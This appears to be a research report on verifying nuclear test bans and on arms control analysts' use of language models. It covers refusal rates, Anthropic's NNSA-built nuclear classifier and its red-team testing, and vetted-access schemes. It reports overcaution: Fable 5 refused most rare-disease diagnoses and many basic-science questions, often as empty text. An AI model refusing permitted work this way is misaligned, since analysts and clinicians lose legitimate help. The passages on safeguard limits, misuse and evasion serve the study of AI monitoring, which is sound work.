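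On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from around Lop Nur, China's main test site, about 450 miles away. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Connecticut Public, 2026). China had already responded to the accusation by urging the United States to uphold the moratorium on testing, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

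The CTBTO (2026) published a second statement from Floyd the same day. The network had in fact detected two very small seismic events near Lop Nur, 12 seconds apart. It can currently identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these two were far below that level. Floyd said that nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone. Yeaw had described a single explosion, but the coordinates in the statement are about 60 kilometres apart. Location estimates from such weak signals are rough, however.

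The two CTBTO statements are compatible, but someone who saw only the first might conclude that the network had recorded nothing. An AI summary based on news coverage from early February could make the same mistake, so an analyst should ask for the date of each statement the summary relies on.

In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, looked for independent evidence of the test. They compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They searched earthquake databases and found no event at the site. The US Geological Survey had recorded a magnitude 4.1 event on the evening of the alleged test, but it was about 200 kilometres away, and they thought a connection unlikely. A program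 that matched events only by date and region might have presented this earthquake as confirmation.

Rodgers and Bermudez found no indicators of a test, but called the open evidence inconclusive. Lop Nur is large, so a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site, or in the tunnel area without leaving a mark visible in these two images. They also noted that American intelligence agencies have many more sources. Their study quotes only the CTBTO's first statement, so it doesn't take account of the two small events.

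Nobody has publicly settled the question since. According to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 on quiet talks between Washington and Beijing about China's arsenal, amid American doubts about China's compliance with the test ban.

### How much a missing signal proves

Finding no sign of a nuclear test is stronger evidence that none took place when the monitoring network is more likely to identify such a test. Suppose that, before looking at the data, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a test took place. Finding no sign of one lowers that chance to about 0.6% if the network would identify a test of the suspected size 95% of the time, but only to about 9.5% if it would identify one 5% of the time.

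The same reasoning explains why stations that detect nothing are so useful in the study by Cohen and colleagues. A missing detection is strong evidence against an event the station should have recorded, but almost no evidence against one too small for it to detect.

Better software can extract somewhat more from weak recordings, but it can't recover information that no station recorded. A classifier could still assign, for example, a 90% chance of an explosion to the events at Lop Nur. To find out whether that figure was reliable, developers would have to test the classifier on explosions and earthquakes of similar size, recorded at similar distances in similar rock. Without such a test, the figure reflects patterns from larger or nearer events, and "cause unknown" is the better entry in the record.

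More evidence would have to come from closer to the event. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, but only once it is in force. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the United States propose reciprocal visits to the American, Russian and Chinese test sites, which could start before then.

### Four test sites seen from above

Satellite images can show whether a state is keeping a test site ready for use. Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification* examined four sites between July 2023 and March 2024:

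| Site | What the analysts observed |
|---|---|
| Punggye-ri, North Korea | Maintenance only, but a test might need little further visible preparation |
| Novaya Zemlya, Russia | Maintenance and modernisation, with at least six tunnels that looked usable from outside |
| Nevada, United States | Maintenance and modernisation, consistent with published US policy |
| Lop Nur, China | Maintenance and possible expansion, including a new tunnel and drilling of unclear purpose |

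The analysts saw no sign that any of the four countries was about to conduct a full-scale test. They couldn't rule out very small nuclear experiments in any of them, because such experiments may leave little or nothing visible to satellites.

Analysts need context to interpret satellite images. *Harnessing Satellite Imagery Analysis for CTBT Verification* (Shin, Degtyarev and colleagues, 2025) presents images of a tunnel in Nevada after a chemical explosion on 18 October 2023. The images show that equipment had moved, which the analysts could interpret because they knew about the explosion. Similar movement at a site whose government publishes nothing would have several possible explanations.

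Satellite images aren't part of the CTBTO's monitoring network, though the treaty allows states to consider adding them. Shin and colleagues suggest that images could help a state make its case for an on-site inspection and help inspectors plan it.

### Measuring very small experiments with the host's consent

Inspectors at a test site would still have to decide whether an experiment broke the rules. The treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion. The United States interprets the ban as "zero yield", which forbids any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction but permits experiments that stop short of one. Distant sensors can't reliably verify compliance with that rule.

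de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, propose a method for inspectors whom the host has let in. States usually carry out very small experiments inside a closed steel vessel. Inspectors would place a gamma-ray detector outside the vessel, between a month and a year after the experiment, and a model would estimate from the reading how much nuclear energy the experiment had released. Machine learning is useful here because the reading also depends on facts that inspectors may not know, such as how long ago the experiment took place.

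The researchers trained and tested their models entirely on simulated data. They simulated 6.6 million combinations of conditions and added ten versions of random noise to each, which gave 66 million spectra. They kept all ten versions of a combination together in either the training or the test data, so the models couldn't score well by recognising near-copies of training spectra.

In one task, the model decided whether an experiment had exceeded an agreed energy limit. At one of the limits tested, it was right more than 95% of the time even for experiments within 10% of the limit. Nearly all its errors were on experiments close to the limit. At a higher limit, it wrongly flagged 13% of experiments that were 10% below the limit and passed 2% of those that were 30% above it. In the other task, it estimated the experiment's energy, with an average error of 12.4%.

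These results show that the signal contains enough information, provided that the simulation is accurate. The same simulation produced the training data and the test data, so the test can't reveal the simulation's errors. Only a state that conducts such experiments could supply real measurements, and a rival would want to know how it had chosen them. A version of the model that used only the most informative parts of the spectrum sorted experiments almost as well as the full model, and it would give two governments less to examine.

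The method also estimates the energy released, but the American interpretation of the ban depends on whether a chain reaction sustained itself, which the estimate doesn't directly show. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues hope their work will prompt states to discuss whether an agreed energy limit would be easier to verify. With a limit, the equipment could also report only whether an experiment stayed below it, as with an information barrier, so the host wouldn't have to reveal the exact figure. But a limit would permit some experiments that the zero-yield rule forbids, and supporters of a complete ban could reasonably object even if the measurements were perfect.

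## Using language models on weapons-related questions

Analysts usually have to read up on a subject before they can interpret a new tunnel at a test site or an odd entry in a declaration. A language model can do some of that reading for them, but using one for questions about weapons programmes carries particular risks. The model may invent an answer or refuse a legitimate question, and the company that runs it may learn from the question what the analyst is working on.

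### What analysts ask for

Translating technical papers is the most obvious use. The main risk is mistranslating technical terms, as with the chemical names in declarations. The Russian word *obogashchenie*, for example, covers both enriching uranium and concentrating ore at a mine, so a mistranslated heading can make a mining project look like a sensitive nuclear one. A model will usually pick the right meaning if it has the whole paper, but it may not if it has only a title or a table.

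Analysts also ask language models to summarize a state's publications, such as ten years of annual reports from its atomic energy agency. A summary can easily miss what the reports leave out. If the agency stops mentioning a project after 2023, it may have cancelled the project or made it secret, and either would interest the analyst. It is safer to ask for a table with one row per year, a page number for each entry and a blank where the report has nothing on the subject.

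Export control lists, which name the goods that companies may sell abroad only with a licence, are written for engineers. An analyst may ask a model what a listed machine does, which ordinary industries buy it, and whether a product in a company's catalogue might fall under the entry. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, suggest that language models could flag controlled items, investigate buyers, and help customs officers recognise sensitive goods from pictures. A model can quote an outdated version of the list or make up an entry number, but the analyst can catch either mistake by checking the current list.

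Drafting is the last common request. A model that condenses an analyst's notes can turn "may be a fuel store" into "a fuel store", so the analyst has to compare every firm statement in the draft with the notes.

*Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* (Bajema, 2024) is an early guide to such uses for diplomats and policymakers, with a worksheet for planning them and instructions for uploading documents to a chatbot. The tools it recommends have changed much since, but its warnings about invented answers and data privacy still apply. It did not give refusals their own heading among the flaws and risks it covered, but less than two years later they can be the main obstacle in some technical fields.

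### How accurate the answers are

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how accurately language models answer nonproliferation questions or how often they refuse them, though related tests give some indication.

The closest match is an older test from 2024, in which OpenAI gave its o1 model 222 multiple-choice questions on topics relevant to nonproliferation, including detection, reactor physics and the theft of nuclear material. The version with safeguards did 20% better than the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI was measuring how much the model could help someone build a weapon, so a high score, which an analyst would welcome, would be a reason for it to worry.

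*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, tested nine models on 1,239 nuclear engineering questions. The questions came from a textbook and from experts, and an older language model wrote some of them. The best models answered about 79% correctly. This figure may understate what models can do, because the tested models are older than today's best and had to answer without showing any reasoning. The answer key may also contain errors. Four leading models all scored between 79% and 80% on the yes-or-no questions, as one would expect if some of those questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer in the key.

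Textbook questions are also easier to answer from public text than questions about a secretive state. Bajema and Zarka (2025) point out in *Revolution or Evolution*, a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, that data on weapons programmes are often scarce or classified, and that users without expertise may not be able to tell sound answers from false ones. They were writing about people who might want to build weapons, but a newcomer at a think tank has the same difficulty. They recommend retrieval or retraining on specialised material, both of which need expert work.

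Some questions require a judgement, such as whether a state's conduct looks like preparation for a weapons programme. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked eight leading models to choose what a government should do in nuclear policy scenarios, including ones on nonproliferation and arms control. The models' choices often changed when the researchers ran the same scenario again. Changing which state was making the decision affected the choices more than adding sentences that urged a nuclear strike.

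The benchmark measured tendencies and had no right answers, but it suggests two simple checks. An analyst can ask the same question several times in separate conversations. If the answers differ, the model has no stable basis for any of them. If they agree, they may still all repeat a mistake from the model's training text. The analyst can also change the country's name and keep the rest of the evidence the same. If the model calls a building suspicious in Iran and ordinary in Brazil, its judgement rests on the country's reputation. That may be reasonable background, but the analyst shouldn't count it as evidence from the image.

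### Refusals of legitimate questions

The best recent evidence on refusals comes from medicine. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave four models standard test questions in July 2026 and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. One was Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model the American company Anthropic offered to the public.

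| Type of question | Share refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Specialist exam questions with images | 8.0% |
| Specialist exam questions, text only | 12.4% |
| Medical licensing exam | 17.4% |
| Questions about research abstracts | 20.0% |
| Questions about tissue images | 41.5% |
| Diagnosis of rare diseases | 99.4% |

The other three models (two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5) refused at most 0.4% of the text questions. When Fable 5 answered, it was at least as accurate as any of them. On the licensing exam, it got 79.7% of all questions right, the lowest score of the four, but 96.6% of those it answered.

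The refusals depended on the subject of the question. On the licensing exam, 92% of them were in the part that tests basic science, such as how a drug or an organ works. Most of the rare-disease questions contained only a list of symptoms. The researchers had first introduced the model as an assistant to a specialist physician. When they removed that introduction, it still refused 91% of the questions it had refused before. The model was also inconsistent, diagnosing two of three patients with the same inherited condition and refusing to diagnose the third.

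If nuclear and chemical questions produce the same pattern, analysts would get refusals mostly when they ask how something works, such as equipment on a control list, and would get answers about treaties and politics. Explaining that one works for a research institute might not help much. But the pattern comes from medical questions to one model, and later versions may behave differently. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model handles dangerous requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones, so a developer can sometimes improve both at once.

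Models that rarely refuse can still refuse important questions. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of models on military rules and law, found that the model that refused most often turned down only nine questions, or 1.7%. The few refusals tended to be on the questions with the gravest consequences, such as when soldiers may use force.

Refusals do the most damage when nobody notices them. Suppose software sends 10,000 articles to a model and asks which ones concern a weapons programme. Fifty do. The model refuses to process a fifth of those 50 and one in 1,000 of the others, so about ten relevant and ten irrelevant articles get no answer. If the software records a missing answer as "not relevant", the analyst loses ten of the 50 relevant articles. This can easily happen, because in one of the medical tests 87% of Fable 5's refusals came back as empty text. If the software instead puts refused articles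 in a separate pile, the analyst should read that pile first, because half of it is relevant, compared with one in 200 articles in the whole collection.

### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Providers also run separate software to detect dangerous conversations. The best-documented example for nuclear subjects is a classifier that Anthropic built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The project addressed a gap that OpenAI had acknowledged when it tested o1 without classified information. OpenAI wrote that a full evaluation would need the Energy Department's help.

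NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, deliberately trying to get harmful answers from them. They then drew up a list of indicators that separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list in a form they could share with a private company, and Anthropic's staff used it to build a classifier.

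To test the classifier, the NNSA and Anthropic needed conversations they could share without revealing the NNSA's secrets or Anthropic's user data. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA staff checked whether the results matched the intended labels, then Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

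In preliminary tests the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These three figures are enough to work out the mix of prompts in the test. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a miss. If c is the share of prompts that were concerning, the misses make up 0.052 × c of the total, and this must equal the 3.8% of labels that were wrong:

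0.052 × c = 0.038, so c ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the test prompts were concerning, whereas almost all real conversations are harmless, so the classifier's overall accuracy on the test is a poor guide to how well it works in use. A program that labelled everything "concerning" would have been right about 73% of the time on the test, and one that labelled every real conversation "benign" would almost always be right but would miss every concerning one.

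The small number of benign prompts is a bigger limitation. Anthropic doesn't give the exact number of prompts, but if there were 300, about 80 were benign. By the 3/n rule, no false alarms among 80 prompts still allows an actual false alarm rate of nearly 4%. Suppose a provider screens 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects, ten of them concerning. A classifier that detects 94.8% of concerning conversations would probably catch nine or ten of them, but at a 3.75% false alarm rate it would also flag about 3,750 harmless ones.

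| True false alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are concerning |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | About 4,000 | 1 in 420 |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | About 10 | 1 in 2 |

The published test results are consistent with every row of this table. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, Anthropic would need about 30,000 harmless nuclear conversations with no false alarms. The conversations would have to include hard cases, such as an analyst asking what a building at a known weapons site is for.

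The 5.2% miss rate is easy to mistake for a false alarm rate. Axios made this mistake in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* and had to correct the story. With a 5.2% false alarm rate, the example above would have produced 5,200 false alarms.

The reported detection rate may also be too high. Anthropic derived the test prompts from the NNSA's examples and improved the classifier over several rounds of testing. It hasn't said whether the final figures come from prompts kept out of those rounds. Prompts from someone with a real weapons project may be less plainly worded than the synthetic ones.

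### What happened with real conversations

Anthropic then ran the classifier on some real Claude conversations, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Real conversations were more varied than the synthetic ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news.

A second step, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, corrected these false alarms by reviewing several flagged conversations together. With this extra context, the system correctly classified the exchanges as harmless discussions of current events. Anthropic does not report how many false alarms there were or how many the second step cleared, but the potential gain is large. If a second step cleared 95% of the 4,000 false alarms in the table's first row and kept 95% of the real cases, about 200 false alarms and nine real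 cases would remain, or one real case in 23 flags.

The second step never receives conversations that the classifier fails to flag, so it can't recover them. Anthropic's evidence that the classifier also catches concerning conversations in use comes from its own red team, whose members were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts. The classifier flagged the prompts, and the testers didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the original test because nobody wrote the prompts to test the classifier, but testers trying to sound concerning are easier to recognise than people trying to seem harmless.

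Such a system may have difficulty judging an arms control analyst. News readers ask a few questions during a crisis and then stop, while an analyst may ask about the same country's reactors for months, in technical language. Reviewing the analyst's conversations together would help if they showed a steady interest in satellite images and treaty compliance. It could also make the analyst look worse, because someone working on a weapons programme would probably show sustained technical interest too. Much depends on who reviews the difficult cases, since a reviewer who knows the field is more likely to recognise an analyst's question. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic was recruiting specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological harm in July 2026.

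### Whether the caution is worth its cost

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts the classifier's value. According to the institute's summary of her comments to WIRED, she called Anthropic's promise a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier protects nothing.

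Anthropic's published case for the classifier partly answers this. The company is concerned that models may give users dangerous technical knowledge as they become more capable, and it presents the classifier as a way to monitor for that. A model can be useful to a proliferator without revealing secrets. In its evaluation of GPT-4, which Pan and Cheng quote, OpenAI named as a key risk the model's ability to produce information that is public but hard to find, which saves research time. Newer models can also work through calculations whose results don't appear in their training data.

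Khlaaf's argument is stronger if she means that the classifier's accuracy doesn't measure how much safety it adds. The added safety depends on what the models could tell a determined user without the classifier. The NNSA spent a year assessing this, but neither it nor Anthropic has published the results, so outsiders can't tell how large the danger was without the classifier.

The Vienna Center's report gives her scepticism some support. Bajema and Zarka spent a year collecting specialists' views through interviews, a survey and a workshop, with funding from the US Defense Department. They conclude that AI does more to make nuclear weapons development efficient than to make it accessible, because materials, facilities and skilled people remain the main barriers. States with their own experts and secret data would gain most, and they have little need for a public chatbot. However, the report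 rests on expert opinion gathered before the current generation of models existed.

The balance may be different for chemical and biological weapons. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, note that several leading developers recently added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons (PBS News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles*, emphasises that hostile users got as far as they did despite the safeguards. Anthropic could report only the cases it detected.

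Pan and Cheng argue that AI could reduce weapons risks as well as add to them, and that companies have too little reason to develop the useful tools. They propose taxing AI products according to the weapons risk each one creates, with credits for companies that build nonproliferation tools or pay for research and training. The uses they describe are plausible, and several, such as reviewing surveillance footage, are already in place. But they give no measurement of how much any tool has reduced proliferation, and some of their examples, such as software that matches company names against control lists, predate today's language models.

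Overall, this evidence favours answering ordinary background questions on nuclear subjects. Refusing to explain what a cooling pond does slows an analyst down and does almost nothing to hinder a weapons programme. The case for answering is weaker for detailed questions about toxic chemicals, because a novice might gain more from the answers and the developers themselves are unsure.

Developers also differ in what they disclose about their safeguards. Anthropic has published test figures for its nuclear classifier and planned to share its approach with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI's reported improvement for GPT-6 Astra covers harmful requests in general. An analyst can't tell from either company's figures which model would refuse fewer nonproliferation questions.

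### What a question gives away

A question can reveal as much as a document. Suppose an analyst asks whether a named trading company in Dubai has bought a certain type of pump for a particular Iranian firm. Anyone who reads the question learns which companies are under suspicion and what the analyst thinks they are buying, and a month of such questions would outline the investigation. If the questions leak, the companies may change their names and suppliers, and if the suspicion is wrong, the leak may harm an innocent firm.

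The provider receives every question sent to an online model and may store it. A person is also more likely to read an analyst's questions than most users' questions, because classifiers flag weapons-related conversations for review. Before using an online model, an analyst should find out how long the provider keeps conversations, whether it trains new models on them, and who may read the flagged ones.

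Leaving out names protects the investigation, but it also removes context that makes the question look harmless. If an analyst asks "Which industries use this pump?" and also names an exporter and mentions sanctions, the question is recognisably an investigator's. Without those details, it could come from a buyer. An analyst who hides more may therefore get more refusals and flags.

Splitting the work is often better. The analyst can ask the online model general questions whose answers are in public sources, then compare the answers with the names and shipments on a local machine. If even the general question would reveal the suspicion, because only one country is known to be buying the item, the analyst should do the whole task on the local machine.

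### When a local open-weight model is the better choice

Many organisations can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, which keeps their questions in-house. Inspectorates already have to work this way with confidential material, as the IAEA does with its offline chatbot. Independent groups can choose whether to do so, and recent events are a further reason for them to keep a local model available.

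In June 2026 Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Fable 5 became publicly available to software developers again on 1 July, more than two weeks later, according to Okonkwo and colleagues. Parts of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, also lost Mythos 5 that month (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). A research group in Europe or Asia that relies on one American model could lose it in the middle of an investigation, much as analysts lost satellite images of Iran.

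How much accuracy the group loses by using a local model depends on which one it can run. In the Los Alamos test, the open-weight gpt-oss-120B answered 79.2% of the nuclear engineering questions correctly, about the same as the 78.9% for GPT-5.4, which runs only on its provider's servers. But Llama 3 8B, a much smaller open-weight model, scored 62%, and Mistral 7B only 35%. A small model may run on a laptop, while the large one needs a server with expensive graphics processors. The strongest online models are also newer than any in that test, so the gap between local and online models on difficult questions is probably wider than these scores suggest.

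A local model doesn't guarantee fewer refusals. The two models that refused most often in the military test, Qwen 3 Next 80B and DeepSeek R1, are both open-weight. But a local model's refusals stay the same until the group replaces it, while a provider can tighten its filters at any time.

| Task | Better choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a difficult published paper | Online | Quality matters more, and the text is public |
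| Explaining an entry on a public control list | Online, checked against the list | The question reveals little |
| Following up an unpublished lead that names companies | Local | The question reveals the investigation |
| Sorting thousands of public articles every week | Local, if it does well on a sample | Steady behaviour and no dependence on a provider |
| Anything from a confidential declaration | Local | Confidentiality rules forbid the alternative |

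A local model also lacks the monitoring that catches misuse online. Pan and Cheng argued in April 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful open-weight model, that detecting misuse and enforcing safety rules are no longer possible once anyone can run such a model at home. Developers can still detect misuse of the strongest models, which run on their own servers, where Anthropic found the misuse it reported in September. But Pan and Cheng are right about local models, and responsibility for preventing misuse passes to whoever runs them.

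An institute that installs a language model should keep its own log of questions and decide who may see it. The log is as sensitive as the questions, so it needs the same protection. Retraining a model to stop it refusing weapons-related questions adds another risk, because anyone who copies the retrained model gets one that no longer refuses them. The institute can avoid this risk by trying another model or leaving a difficult question to a colleague who knows the subject.

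Since published tests don't cover this work, a group has to run its own. It could take 100 questions from past investigations whose answers are now public and put them to each model it is considering, counting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. If a model refuses none of the 100, its true refusal rate on such questions could still be about 3%. The questions should come only from finished and published cases, because asking an online model reveals them to its provider.

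## Giving analysts access without helping proliferators

A research group that tests several models on its own past cases may find that the best one refuses its questions, and that the provider offers a less restricted version only to approved customers. Whether the group should get that version depends partly on who else would get it. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI companies' decisions about releasing advanced models can now directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. But withholding a model also hinders the people who look for secret weapons programmes, because they use the same tools.

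### A race between hiding and finding

David Allison and Stephen Herzog built a simple model of this race in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They give one score, P, to technologies that help a state build nuclear weapons unnoticed, and another, D, to technologies that help others notice. The difference is their "relative advantage index":

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

When the index is negative, detection is ahead. P starts at 20 and D at 50 because most specialists think detection currently leads. The units are arbitrary, and only the gap between P and D matters.

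P then grows quickly and levels off at 120, since software can't remove the need for materials and factories. Allison and Herzog try three speeds, with P initially doubling every three years, every 25 months or every seven months. D rises in steps, because governments have usually improved detection after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. In one version D gets two modest upgrades in ten years, and in the other it gets three large ones, the first after a year. As the gap moves in the proliferators' favour, a secret programme becomes less likely to be detected, and once it is wide, more states attempt one.

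The table gives the chance that at least one secret programme goes undetected over ten years:

| Growth of technologies that help proliferators | Modest upgrades to detection | Large, early upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every three years | 16% | Under 1% |
| Doubling every 25 months | 30% | About 12% |
| Doubling every seven months | 76% | About 59% |

Early investment in detection nearly eliminates the risk in the slow case but does much less in the fast one. On the model's assumptions, the fast version of P overtakes D after about 13 months with modest upgrades and about 17 months with large ones, a delay of about four months. Allison and Herzog conclude that, at that speed, governments gain more from export controls, limits on access to AI model files, and efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

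They offer the model as a way to structure the argument and don't claim that it predicts anything. Its percentages depend on assumed inputs, such as a 5% annual chance that some state starts a secret programme. Nobody has measured P, so nobody can say which row of the table describes the world. AI systems have improved very fast, but P also covers everything else that a state needs to build a weapon unnoticed.

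The model also treats the two kinds of technology as separate, but a single language model can raise both scores. If wider access to a tool adds a to P and b to D, it favours detection only when b is larger than a, which would require several conditions to hold.

An AI tool improves detection only if it supplies something that detection lacks. Satellite analysts lack time, so a tool that searches images helps them a good deal. Inspectors in Iran lacked access, which such a tool doesn't supply.

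Inspectorates also need to start using the tool soon. Allison and Herzog warn that promising algorithms may go unused for years because of sovereignty concerns, commercial secrecy, slow validation and bureaucratic inertia. Secret programmes face fewer such delays. Releasing a model to everyone on the same day could therefore help proliferators immediately but improve detection only three years later.

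Finally, access has to help analysts more than proliferators, which depends mostly on the task. A tool that finds construction sites in satellite images helps analysts much more, while detailed help with a production process does the opposite. Translation helps both, but a state with its own translators gains little from it. Most analyst requests are closer to the first example, which favours giving analysts wide access to tools like it and restricting the rest.

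### Four ways to provide access

An analyst can get at a capable model in four ways, which differ in who controls the machine and who checks the user.

| Arrangement | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | Who keeps the logs | Who can end access | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model with safeguards | Anyone with an account | Most background questions, translation and drafting | The provider, usually for a limited time | The provider, or its government by order | It blocks honest questions, and one order can cut off everyone |
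| Vetted account | Organisations or people whose identity and purpose the provider has checked | Some subjects that the public version blocks | The provider, or the customer under newer schemes | The provider, or its government by order | It turns away small or unfamiliar groups and can admit dishonest ones with good credentials |
| Model inside an institution | Staff whom the institution authorises | Everything the installed model can do, including work on confidential data | The institution | The institution, since nobody outside can recall the files | Weak internal supervision, or a copy that leaves the building |
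| Government-controlled facility | People the government has cleared, for approved projects | Classified data and models with few restrictions | The government | The government | It excludes most foreigners, and outsiders can't check the results |

Public models block some honest questions on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous. With this "safety margin", a classifier that is slightly wrong still stops the dangerous requests. Anthropic made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate users. The paper is discussing cybersecurity, but the same reasoning explains why an arms control analyst may get refusals that look foolish.

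A developer can shrink the margin as its classifiers improve. Anthropic changed its rules for biology in August 2026, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer cases in which the system switched to a weaker model. The change helped most with everyday medical questions. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Toxicology is the subject chemical weapons analysts are most likely to ask about. Being sent to a weaker model is a smaller loss than a refusal if the analyst knows it happened and records which model answered.

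Inspectorates already need the third arrangement, a local model, for confidential declarations, but with it they have to prevent misuse themselves. A government-controlled facility makes sense where the work needs secret data, as when American nuclear weapons specialists tested Claude in a secure environment. It is a poor fit for an international inspectorate, whose findings have to persuade governments that have never had access to the facility.

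### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's four levels

The most detailed public proposal for deciding who gets access to which AI tools comes from biology. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group that works on nuclear and biological dangers, sorts specialised biological models into four risk levels. Arms control analysts would be safer calling its approach "vetted access", because inspectors use "managed access" to mean shielding secrets during a visit.

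The level depends on how far someone could misuse the tool. A model gets a higher level if its developers trained or validated it on new laboratory data, if it can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism. The level determines who may use the model, with different rules for full and hosted access. A user with full access gets the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A user with hosted access sends requests to a copy that stays on the developer's computers.

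| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may have hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General model of many organisms' sequences, not validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus commonly used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
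| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

Hosted access always gets the lighter check because the developer can still watch and intervene. Several experts interviewed for the framework pointed out that even a simple count of each user's queries can reveal unusual behaviour. Once a user has downloaded the full model, nobody can monitor use this way, and a technically able user can remove the built-in safeguards. Hosting also helps honest users who lack powerful computers or the skill to install the model.

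Higher levels of access require stricter checks. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a real interest in such tools. To show a reason for access, the user must also prove their identity, by video call or official document, and show that they belong to the scientific community, for example through publications. For a specific project, the developer checks funding papers and may call a colleague of the applicant. Companies that make DNA to order already use similar checks on customers.

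Carter and Butchello based the framework on six case studies, interviews with 15 people and a workshop, so it represents informed opinion and can't show how many dishonest applicants such checks would stop. The interviewees worried more about honest applicants, because tests of legitimacy tend to favour rich, established institutions over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a person to judge each application, because automated checks would make this bias worse.

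### Do the levels work for nuclear and chemical analysis?

Requiring stricter checks for more dangerous tools, and lighter ones for hosted access, makes as much sense for chemistry as for biology. Tools that design toxic small molecules are already one of the framework's eight categories. The library of predicted toxic agents that the OPCW's advisers discussed would clearly belong at level 4, and laboratories would get only hosted access to it.

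The fit is worse for general language models. Carter and Butchello rate each tool as a whole, which works when a tool does one thing. If a language model can both translate newspapers and discuss nerve agents, its most dangerous ability sets its level, and a translator faces checks meant for a weapons chemist. Rating each task would work better for these models. Translating a published paper or explaining an entry on a public control list would be level 1. Matching an unknown sample against predicted toxic compounds would be level 3 or 4. A classifier would have to tell the tasks apart, and it would sometimes make mistakes.

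Affiliation is also weaker evidence in nuclear matters than in biology. Much of the concern in biology is about malicious individuals or small groups, and an employer's confirmation is useful evidence about them. The main nuclear concern is governments, and a scientist in a state's secret programme may have a real university post, publications and a grant. That scientist could pass checks that an honest freelance investigator would fail.

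Suppose 2,000 people apply for vetted access and four of them are dishonest. Checks that stop three of the four and wrongly reject 5% of honest applicants would turn away about 100 honest analysts and still admit one dishonest one. If all four have state backing and genuine jobs, the checks may stop none of them. The provider then has to rely on what it can observe after admitting them, and on never unlocking anything that would be disastrous in one person's hands.

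Some applicants may be unable or unwilling to show a software company their project papers. A vaccine researcher can usually share a grant application, but an inspector can't share a file on a suspected violation, and a think tank may not want to reveal which trading company it is investigating. The employer could instead confirm that the applicant works on verification and name the type of task, without naming the state or firm.

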